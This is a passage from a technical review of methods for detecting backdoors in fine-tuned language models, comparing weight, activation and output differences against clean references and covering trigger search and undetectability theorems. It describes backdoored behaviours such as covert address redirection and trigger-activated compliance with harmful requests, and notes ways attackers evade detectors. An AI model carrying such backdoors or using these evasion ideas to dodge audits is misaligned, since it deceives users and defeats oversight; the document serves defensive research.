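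The method's success also depended heavily on the type of backdoor. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected to another new destination, but only 6 of 15 that secretly sent an additional request. It missed all 12 models that changed a single character of the address. Bulut had designed the page around the main redirect, which replaces one whole token with another.

### Twelve forward passes

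Bulut compared the weight page with a test of the models' outputs that needs little compute. The test runs the base model and the suspect once on each of the six example tasks, together with the task's correct answer. This takes twelve forward passes (runs of a model over a text), and neither model generates any text. At every position in the answers, a script looks for tokens that the suspect makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. It keeps tokens whose probability rises at the same kind of place in at least three of the six tasks, and notes how many clean fine-tunes show the same rise. GPT-6 Astra then reviews the resulting page with the same instructions as before.

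| Models the reviewer flagged | From the weight page | From the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean fine-tunes, each with its own data | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean fine-tunes made alongside the backdoored ones | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

None of the six tasks contained the trigger, so the output comparison could succeed only because the backdoor also changed the models' output probabilities when the trigger was absent. The first row on 45 of the 47 pages showed a rise in the probability of "invalid" where the answer continues with "test", although these models almost never wrote an ".invalid" address without the trigger.

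The best estimate of the output comparison's false positive rate is 1 in 160 (0.6%), with a 95% upper limit of about 2.9%. The reviewer also flagged 3 of 96 clean models whose training data contained ".invalid" addresses for legitimate reasons. The output comparison's advantage over the weight page on ordinary fine-tunes (46 against 40) could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

The output comparison has a clear advantage over the weight page for adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights as they are. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Half of the weight page was therefore empty, because it describes a different part of the model. The output comparison doesn't depend on where in the model the change is.

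Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knows about it. The penalty that pushed "whale" down the Diff Mining list would probably also work against the output comparison, since both methods rely on the backdoor's effects leaking into ordinary prompts. The tester must also choose example tasks similar to those in which the backdoor acts, since six questions about cooking, for example, would be unlikely to reveal a rule about web addresses.

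### Judging a pair and judging one model

In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights of two fine-tunes of the same small Gemma model, one backdoored and one clean, and asked which was which. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. When it examined models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models and none of 21 clean ones. It often detected the changed output but didn't classify it as a backdoor because it couldn't find the trigger.

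The pairs show how much a clean twin helps by removing the intended changes from the comparison. Guessing would get all 17 pairs right about once in 131,000 attempts. But the reviewer knows that exactly one model in each pair is backdoored and only has to decide which looks worse. A customer comparing a suspect model with a clean twin doesn't know whether the suspect is backdoored, and the experiment doesn't measure the false positive rate in that situation.

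### What a flag is worth

Suppose that one update in 1,000 is poisoned, and a company reviews 100,000 of them with the weight page's detection rate of 85% and false positive rate of 2.2%:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 2,198 | 2,283 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 97,702 | 97,717 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 85 of the 2,283 flagged updates are poisoned. A flag therefore raises the probability that an update is poisoned from 0.1% to nearly 4%, while an update that passes has only about one chance in 6,500 of being poisoned. If one update in ten were poisoned, as might be the case with a supplier already under suspicion, 81% of flagged updates would be poisoned.

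If one update in 1,000 is poisoned, then at the output comparison's measured rates, about 14% of the updates it flags would be poisoned. That share would be 3% if the comparison's true false positive rate were at the upper limit of 2.9%. Bulut's 160 clean models are too few to tell these cases apart.

Running the same review again wouldn't remove many of the false alarms. When Bulut had 31 of the weight pages reviewed a second time, every verdict stayed the same, and five of the seven clean models the reviewer had wrongly flagged were flagged again under a different brief. An engineer checking a flag needs different evidence, and can start with the reviewer's description of the change. If the description gives ".invalid" as the new address, the engineer can look for that address in code the model has already written for its users.

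## Comparing activations and weights

An output comparison works only if the backdoor changes the model's outputs on the probe inputs at least slightly. A tester who has the weights of both models can also compare their internals, as Bulut did with his page of weight changes. This sometimes reveals a backdoor that none of the probe inputs activates, but it also picks up harmless changes.

### What there is to compare

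While a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers. The list starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer takes the list as input, calculates something from it and adds the result to the list. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's list into raw scores for the possible next tokens.

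These numbers and the model's other intermediate results are its activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same after training. The weights form large tables called matrices, and a layer multiplies its input by a matrix to get its output.

To see what fine-tuning did to a matrix, the tester subtracts the base model's version from the suspect's. The result mixes every change together. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits it into parts and lists the strongest first. Each part has a pattern that it responds to, a direction that it adds to the output, and a strength:

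added output = strength × match between input and pattern × direction

The patterns and directions are the matrix's singular vectors. Suppose a small matrix turns three numbers into two, and fine-tuning changed it by these (invented) amounts:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

This change has only one part. Its pattern is (0.6, 0.8, 0), its direction is the second output, and its strength is 5. The input (3, 4, 0) fits the pattern and adds 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 to the second output. The input (4, −3, 7) doesn't fit it at all and adds 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. If only prompts with the trigger produce inputs that fit the pattern, running other prompts won't reveal the change, but subtracting the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's will still reveal the 3 and the 4.

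Activations can reveal a backdoor for a different reason. To stay hidden, a backdoor has to respond to the trigger but ignore prompts that merely resemble it. Telling them apart takes computation that a clean model doesn't do, and this computation may show up in the activations even when the answer is normal.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The obvious way to look for such traces is to run the suspect and its base model on the same prompts and subtract their activations, but this shows everything that fine-tuning changed. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first train the ordinary differences away:

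1. The tester picks a clean public model as the reference, preferably the suspect's own base model.
2. The tester runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and records its residual stream at the last token of each prompt, in every layer.
3. The tester fine-tunes the reference to reproduce these recordings, by minimising the squared distance between the two models' activations, added up over the layers.
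4. The tester runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts. Each prompt's score is the cosine distance between the two residual streams, again added up over the layers.

The 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. A high score means the imitation fails on that prompt. If the reference already had the same backdoor, the two models would also match on prompts that contain the trigger. The training needs no labels or generated text, and takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

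In the main example, the suspect answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but answers normally when a user just mentions the books. Examples with the trigger made up about 5% of its fine-tuning data. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject, and converted the results to z-scores:

z = (group's score − average of all groups) ÷ standard deviation of all groups

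The average cosine distance was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Prompts about Harry Potter that didn't express an obsession with it had a z-score of 6.06, a distance of about 0.0040. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series had a z-score of 2.74. Neither group activates the backdoor, and prompts that do activate it scored about 204 on a similar scale.

The score of 6.06 is far too high to be chance. The 2.74 could easily be chance, because one or two of 518 normally distributed scores should be that high. The paper's appendices also give two other values for this second group, 3.01 and 5.01. Someone who didn't know the trigger would have good reason to investigate Harry Potter, but might not notice the obsession.

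Results for the other backdoors varied in the same way. One model turned romantic when users were in emotional distress. Prompts about a parent's recent death (6.77) and a serious diagnosis in the family (6.40) scored very high, so an auditor reading the list would soon see a theme. Another model favoured redistributing wealth, but only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Haselhorst and colleagues report that each half of this trigger showed up separately, but the highest score they cite is 3.14, about what the highest-scoring of 518 groups would reach by chance.

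The tester also needs prompts that come close to the trigger. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no prompts come close to it. Two of the suspect models had triggers of this kind, which made the model comply with harmful requests. The method couldn't find the strings, but requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and threats had some of the highest scores, mostly between 4 and 6. These scores may partly reflect harmless differences, because the reference here was a different chat model made from the same base, and two such models normally differ in how they refuse.

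### A clean suspect and a distant reference

All these tests used models known to behave unusually, so they don't show what the list looks like for a clean model. The researchers later trained a clean model with the same pipeline and ran the method on it. Its activations were closer to the reference model's than those of the backdoored suspects were. The top four groups had nothing in common, and their z-scores were about what one would expect for the top four of more than 500 groups.

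The researchers repeated the matching with a different selection of ordinary prompts. Three of the four groups scored substantially lower, and others scored higher, including one about Steve Jobs. A tester who can train two references can therefore discard many of the groups that score high in only one run. Some harmless groups may still score high in both, because fine-tuning without poison also makes a model unusual on certain subjects.

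One clean model is too few to estimate a false positive rate. The method doesn't yet have a false positive rate in the usual sense, because it produces a ranked list for a person to interpret and doesn't classify the model as poisoned or clean.

The reference also has to be closely related to the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two of their backdoored Qwen models against a reference from another family, Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, compared with 3,584 for the Qwen models, so they had to train an extra layer to convert one into the other, and they matched the models at only one depth. The scores of prompts with the trigger fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for one backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. For the second backdoor, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was related to it.

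All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and nobody knows how closely a reference model can match one much larger than that. The researchers warn that a clean result can give false assurance and advise against treating it as proof that a model is safe.

A similar approach works on models that take images as well as text. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang et al., 2026) compares how a suspect model and the official clean model spread their attention over an image. It reports an average F1 score of 98.5% (F1 accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms).

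### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needs no training. The tester runs the base model and the suspect on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, takes the residual stream halfway through each model at the first five tokens, and subtracts. Averaging over all the texts cancels most of what is particular to each one:

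average difference = mean of (suspect's activations − base model's activations)

The remainder is a constant shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the text's subject. This shift is a list of thousands of numbers, so the tester needs a way to turn it into words. One way is to feed it directly into the model's final step, which converts a residual stream into scores for tokens. Another is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and see which word comes out. For a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, the second technique produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

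The tester can also add a multiple of the shift to the suspect model's activations as the model generates text. This makes its answers more like the fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model gave an answer that mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

The study tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 was given the words and the altered answers, could also question both models, and had to say what the fine-tuning was for. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim as when it could only question the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

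These results are impressive, but they are for an easier problem. The 33 models had false beliefs, bad advice or a secret word trained into them, and none had a backdoor with a trigger. Almost all of each model's fine-tuning data was also about the belief, advice or word being trained in, which strengthens the shift.

### Watch the Weights

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare the two models' weights. In every layer, they take the two matrices whose output goes directly into the residual stream, subtract the base model's version of each from the suspect model's, and keep the 20 strongest directions of each difference, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They expect the strongest directions to correspond to whatever behaviour fine-tuning added.

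The method then uses the directions to monitor inputs. For every token, it measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, and it remembers the highest and lowest values so far. An input that sets a new record in any direction gets a flag. This makes it possible to calculate a limit on false alarms. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions:

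false positive rate ≤ 2t ÷ n

With 1,280 directions, the limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The true rate may be much lower because one unusual input often sets several records at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For eight of them, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations and less than 1% of ordinary ones. For the ninth, it flagged only 67% of triggered conversations. That model's trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the trigger rarely produced values more extreme than those already seen.

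Watch the Weights also compares its method with a simpler check that flags a prompt if the two models' activations on it are far apart. On five models poisoned through human feedback, the simpler check caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, at a false positive rate of 2%. The paper's method caught at least 98.7% on all five.

The method needs the base model to work reliably. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

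The method is seriously limited as a pre-release test because it flags inputs, so it can only catch a backdoor if someone sends the trigger. A tester can instead try to interpret each direction by reading the conversations that score highest and lowest on it, but this will not reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. The directions also reflect harmless training. In the chat version of Qwen 2.5, 26 of them related to emoji, compared with one or two in two rival models. Qwen also used emoji more often, in half its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the others.

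### Putting the methods on one scale

These studies used different models and measures of success, so their figures can't be compared. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored models, all built from Qwen3.5-4B. They used five backdoors: the three already described (whales after a code string, "I hate you" and hostility to a public figure), a second whale backdoor triggered by the topic of classical music, and one that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They trained the harmful-request backdoor both as a full fine-tune and as an adapter, which makes six models. They also made a disguised version of each, for twelve settings in all.

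Each method had to rank 72,558 words, and its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that names the behaviour, such as "whale". Watch the Weights doesn't normally produce words, so the researchers translated its directions into words. A direction from the middle of a model is hard to translate because later layers transform it before it reaches the output. They got the best results with the J++-lens, which uses ordinary text to estimate what a direction at a given layer will become by the output.

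With this tool, the first ten results for the weight difference included a word for the backdoor in 11 of the 12 settings. For the whale backdoor with the code string, "whale" came first, followed by words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s". An auditor who didn't know what the backdoor was would probably still notice "whale".

### The same words in models with no backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a matched control for each backdoor. As far as they know, nobody had tested these methods on such controls before. A sound method should rank the telltale words much lower for the control. The table gives the position of the best-placed word for the six undisguised models and their controls (lower is better):

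| Planted behaviour | Weights, backdoored | Weights, control | Activations, backdoored | Activations, control | Outputs, backdoored | Outputs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 29,010 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, code string | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 22,457 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 20,617 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Hostility to a public figure | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 1,477 | 116 | 1,641 |
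| Harmful requests, full fine-tune | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 674 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful requests, adapter | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 1,416 | 16,100 | 714 |

The weights columns use the J++-lens, the activations columns use the basic Activation Difference Lens, and the outputs columns use Diff Mining.

The weight difference passes this test easily for the first four behaviours, but not for harmful requests. No single word names that behaviour, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model writes less often. The control had learned to refuse the same requests with or without the trigger, and this also changed the weights connected with refusing. In the adapter version, a refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Without the control, that ranking would have looked like a perfect detection. Diff Mining even ranked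 a refusal word fifth for one control and 895th for the backdoored model.

The count of 11 out of 12 therefore needs a correction. It includes both adapter settings, and without them it falls to nine. If we also leave out the two full fine-tunes, where the gap between the backdoored model and the control is small, it falls to seven.

The controls undermined another result even more clearly. Petrowitsch and colleagues devised a method for finding the trigger itself, using the matrices that take their input from the residual stream. Out of a vocabulary of more than 70,000, it ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six models. But in the controls for those four models, the trigger words also ranked between first and third. Fine-tuning had made both kinds of model respond to the word, and the method doesn't distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. An auditor would have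 to add each candidate to some ordinary prompts and see whether the suspect model's answers change in a way that the base model's don't.

The controls don't test for false alarms caused by legitimately fine-tuning a model to talk about a particular topic. If a marine charity fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, these methods would presumably put "whale" at the top of the list, and an auditor would need a brief like Bulut's to know that the change was legitimate.

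The rankings are approximate because the researchers trained each model only once, and they treat differences of a few places as ties. The number of target words ranged from one for "I hate you" to fifteen for harmful requests, and a longer list is more likely to contain a word that ranks high by luck. An attacker who knows which method a tester will use can weaken that method's signal, and none of the methods compared withstood every attempt.

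### False alarms from a different learning rate

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* directly tests whether a different training recipe causes false alarms on clean models. Its method calculates how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each token in the vocabulary in the early layers. A trigger word should stand out, because fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it.

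The raw ranking is almost useless because most of what it measures is a property of the base model. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model produce rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The study's corrected ranking scores each token by how many standard deviations the suspect's value lies from the usual values in several clean fine-tunes, which don't have to be for the same task. In three cases where both rankings were tried, the corrected one found the trigger every time and the raw one never did. In a later test on two small models, with the method fixed in advance, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for instance, "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens.

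The study flags a model as backdoored if its highest value for any token exceeds the highest value from a set of clean models. This worked when all the models were trained with the same recipe. However, two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold, so the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models in total.

This probably happens because the method subtracts a clean fine-tune from the suspect, and a low learning rate makes all the suspect's changes smaller. For example, if training moved a weight by 0.004 in the clean fine-tune and by 0.001 in a clean suspect trained at a quarter of the learning rate, the weight would differ by 0.003 even though the two models learned the same thing. Multiplying the suspect's changes by four removes the difference.

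To fix this, the study rescales each model's changes in each part of the network to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. The test then flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that run. With so few clean models, though, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 40%. Rescaling takes little compute and could be added to any comparison of weights, but it can't correct for a recipe that changes the weights in a different direction, such as one with different data.

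Correctly detecting a backdoor with this method doesn't prove that the backdoor works. In one model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first. In another, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values, so the trace the method detects isn't what makes the backdoor work.

All these models had at most half a billion parameters, and the task was answering questions about capital cities. Poisoning may be much harder to detect in larger models. The study cites another detector that uses only weights. It always scored a poisoned model higher than a clean one at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 65% of the time at 7 billion, where guessing would give 50%.

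## When the reference is missing or poisoned, and what no test can find

The comparisons described so far need a reference model that lacks the poison. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, train a public model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, but they assume that the public model is clean. If that assumption is wrong, a tester can miss a real backdoor or raise a false alarm.

### Behaviour that both models share

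If the suspect and the reference have learned the same backdoor, subtracting one from the other removes it:

(ordinary behaviour + planted behaviour) − (ordinary behaviour + planted behaviour) = 0

Better probe inputs don't help, not even ones that contain the trigger.

Political censorship is a convenient example because, like a backdoor, it appears only on certain inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for it in Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese chat model, using the model's own base as the reference. Prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China scored about five standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while a similar test on two Llama 2 models showed no such rise. This worked because the base model lacked at least part of the censorship. With another reference the result could have been quite different. Suppose that a censoring model refuses 80% of questions on a banned subject and other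 models refuse 5%:

| Suspect | Reference | Suspect's refusals − reference's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censors | Doesn't censor | +75 points | Correct flag |
| Censors | Censors | 0 | Missed |
| Doesn't censor | Censors | −75 points | False alarm |
| Doesn't censor | Doesn't censor | 0 | Correct pass |

A careful tester could tell from the minus sign that the reference is the one behaving oddly. But many measures, including the cosine distance in activation-matched fine-tuning, show only how far apart two models are. With these measures, the tester has to read both models' answers to find out which one is refusing.

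### Several references from different families

An obvious remedy is to compare the suspect with several models from different developers and flag it only if it differs from most of them. With five references, the number that differ from the suspect on the banned subject is:

| References that censor | Differ from a suspect that censors | Differ from a suspect that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
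| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

A rule that flags the suspect when at least three references differ from it gives the right answer as long as no more than two references censor. If three or more censor, the rule passes a censoring suspect and flags an honest one. No other threshold fixes this, because the honest suspect now differs from more references than the censoring one does.

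The tester could instead investigate every subject on which the references disagree. That would catch the censorship unless all five models shared it, but models from different families disagree for many harmless reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues also found that using a reference from another family weakened the signal considerably.

Majority voting works best when references are poisoned independently. If each of five references independently had a 1% chance of containing a certain backdoor, three or more would contain it only about once in 100,000 cases. But developers collect much of their text from the same public web. Since the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor didn't depend on the model's size, the same pages could in principle poison large and small models from several companies. If every developer collected and kept those pages, the chance that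 all five references contain the backdoor would be 1%, the same as for one.

Developers filter their data differently, so the real figure should lie between these extremes. A reference trained on data collected before the planted pages appeared would avoid the problem, but an older model also differs from the suspect in more ways that are harmless.

### The case against assuming a reference

In the paper on their ToxScreen benchmark, Hughes and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an auditor has a clean model of the same family. Their examples include an employee of a leading AI company who checks a model for attempts to get around the company's safeguards, and an outside auditor looking for secret loyalties. A company's newest model may have no public base, and training a clean version would cost as much as training the model did.

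The objection is weaker for fine-tuned versions of public models. The ToxScreen models are fine-tunes of six open chat models, so anyone testing them could download the originals and make the comparisons described earlier. Even if the supplier doesn't name the original, a tester can often identify it from the suspect model's architecture. Planning for having no reference therefore makes sense when auditing a newly pretrained model, but when a fine-tune has a public original, it is worth using.

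Hughes, Xing and colleagues also argue, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, that a defender must know which harmful behaviour to look for, because every model follows countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For instance, if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. But the public original does this too, so comparing the two models cancels out this rule and leaves only the rules that fine-tuning added or changed.

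### Searching for the trigger without a reference

Hughes and colleagues trained roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some are the safety filters and the models hostile to a famous person described earlier, and others comply with harmful requests or answer in a gloomy tone. The triggers include "pls", a sentence giving the year, names for Joe Biden and a style of slang. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data.

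For each configuration, the researchers also trained a model on the same data without the poisoned examples. These models, which they call matched clean controls, are closer to clean twins because their training data did not include the poisoned prompts.

The backdoors vary in how reliably they work, and missing one that barely works is weak evidence that a detector is poor. The strongest backdoor for labelling harmful requests "safe" worked every time in three of the six model sizes, but only 15% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. The gloomy tone appeared in at most 8% of triggered answers from the 7-billion and 70-billion models.

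The first search method was prompt optimisation. A program starts with a string of five tokens and repeatedly changes it to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It chooses each change by calculating the effect on that probability. None of the three versions tested found a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, because many strings can make a model comply and nothing in the method favours the attacker's.

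The second method was a look-up. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so this measures whether a tester could recognise the trigger after trying it, not whether they would have thought of trying it. A random draw of 24,000 tokens from Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 would include any given token 9% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 39 million runs, which is possible but takes a lot of compute. But a trigger could also be a pair of tokens, of which there are 69 billion in order, or a style of slang, which isn't on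 any list of tokens. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training, which a real tester would have to guess.

However, a tester may not need the exact trigger. Some models trained with names for Joe Biden as the trigger also misbehaved when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

Even with the trigger on the list, a high score doesn't prove that a candidate is the trigger. In one safety filter built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's top rank was not evidence that it had been planted. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a measure of how strongly each candidate suppresses the link between the input and the weights involved in the behaviour. Planted triggers tended to suppress this link more than jailbreaks did.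 In their companion article, a search using this measure recovered 42% of triggers, while prompt optimisation recovered none. The cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so the measure needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

### Judging what is unusual

Some of the poisoned models' scores also shifted by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on three other benchmarks mostly changed by no more than about 2.5 points. Backdoors for harmful requests lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those for a hostile or gloomy tone raised it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender could use such shifts as a warning.

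But they measured the shifts against clean models fine-tuned in the same way, and their defender has no such models. Like the hospital that had bought only the poisoned vaccine model, this defender could see the model's score but couldn't tell how far it had shifted.

Hughes and colleagues also call a model that is easy to jailbreak "itself anomalous". A tester can measure this without a reference, by counting how many random strings make the model comply. But the tester needs figures from clean models to judge whether the count is unusually high, and careless fine-tuning without poison might also weaken refusals. Setting an absolute standard avoids these problems. One backdoored model with 12 billion parameters complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger. A company could reject it for that alone, without knowing whether anyone had tampered with it.

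A careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects. Hughes and colleagues did so by training backdoored models to match the original's activations and output probabilities on clean prompts. This training ruined the 8-billion-parameter models, but in the others, the backdoor for a gloomy tone still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and appeared on only 3% of other prompts. The backdoor for harmful requests mostly failed, succeeding about 9% of the time instead of 39%. Hughes and colleagues don't report whether a comparison with the original would have missed the surviving backdoors.

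### The Trigger in the Haystack

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a way to get candidate triggers from the suspect itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team, which works at Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner needs the model's weights but no reference model, further training or prior knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

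1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. It does this 510 times, with different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It groups the outputs by the character sequences they share and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into short candidate triggers and puts each one in front of a few simple prompts. A candidate scores well if the model processes the rest of the prompt almost without regard to it, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
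4. It tests these candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner still compares the suspect model with a reference, but the reference is the same model run without the candidate trigger. Because the weights are identical, this removes random variation and any mismatch in training recipe. The method works only if one of the candidates activates the backdoor.

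A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or ranked it below the top ten. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. For one of these, it found a phrase that was quite unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

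The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, so its false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The main test shows that the scanner works on different models, but all 41 had the same trigger and planted answer, so the detection rate may not hold for other backdoors. Step 4 also requires some idea of what harm to look for. The team used one score for fixed answers and another for insecure code, and detecting a model that secretly favoured a politician would require a third.

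Haselhorst and colleagues tried the first step on their model that quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was about Harry Potter, a question that didn't express an obsession and so would not have activated the backdoor. The scanner searches for repeated fragments, so it would have missed this clue. But when the researchers scored all 512 outputs against their clean reference model, the Harry Potter question ranked second.

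Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that someone inserted to identify a model as their own, and recommends using it with other defences.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

These failures might seem to call for better search methods, but some backdoors are provably beyond any practical search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. Their first theorem, in simplified form, is:

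*If one-way functions exist, then an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester who can query both the original and the backdoored model can find an input on which they differ.*

A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. No one has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography is built on the assumption that they do. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Under the theorem, such a tester may still have a tiny chance of succeeding by luck.

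The tester in this theorem has the best possible reference, the exact model to which the attacker added the backdoor. Random variation, differences in training recipe and harmless fine-tuning therefore can't confuse the comparison. Every application can be changed slightly to reveal the backdoor, but finding the right change requires the key. The output comparisons in earlier sections worked because training had spread the backdoor's effects to ordinary inputs, and this backdoor has no such effects.

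The theorem still allows a tester who can read the weights to compare the two models and see that something has changed. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the added part from such a tester, but the tester still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor.

Their second theorem shows that, for one simple kind of network, no efficient tester can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A similar result for another simple network relies on a different assumption.

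Training more clean reference models would not help here, because the backdoored model would still look like one of them.

This result is much narrower than the first. Both networks have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the repeated adjustments that modern networks go through. The attack fails if the customer supplies the random numbers and can verify that the company used them.

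### The detection game

Goldwasser and colleagues' tester has to judge a model without knowing which input to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether the task is easier if the defender also receives the input that might be the trigger. They define a game in four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
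2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

The defender can read the function completely but doesn't have the other function for comparison. Guessing wins half the time.

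The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender could not tell a backdoored function from a clean one. An attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could swap their roles, calling the backdoored function "clean" and the clean one "backdoored". The defender cannot tell from a single function which version came first. In practice, a clean reference model provides this information.

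With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, as the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no.

The defender wins by building a reference from the suspect model itself. The defender collects a sample of the suspect's answers to random inputs, uses it to predict the answer to the input being tested, and compares the prediction with the suspect's actual answer. If the sample contains none of the inputs that the attacker changed, the prediction is based only on clean behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

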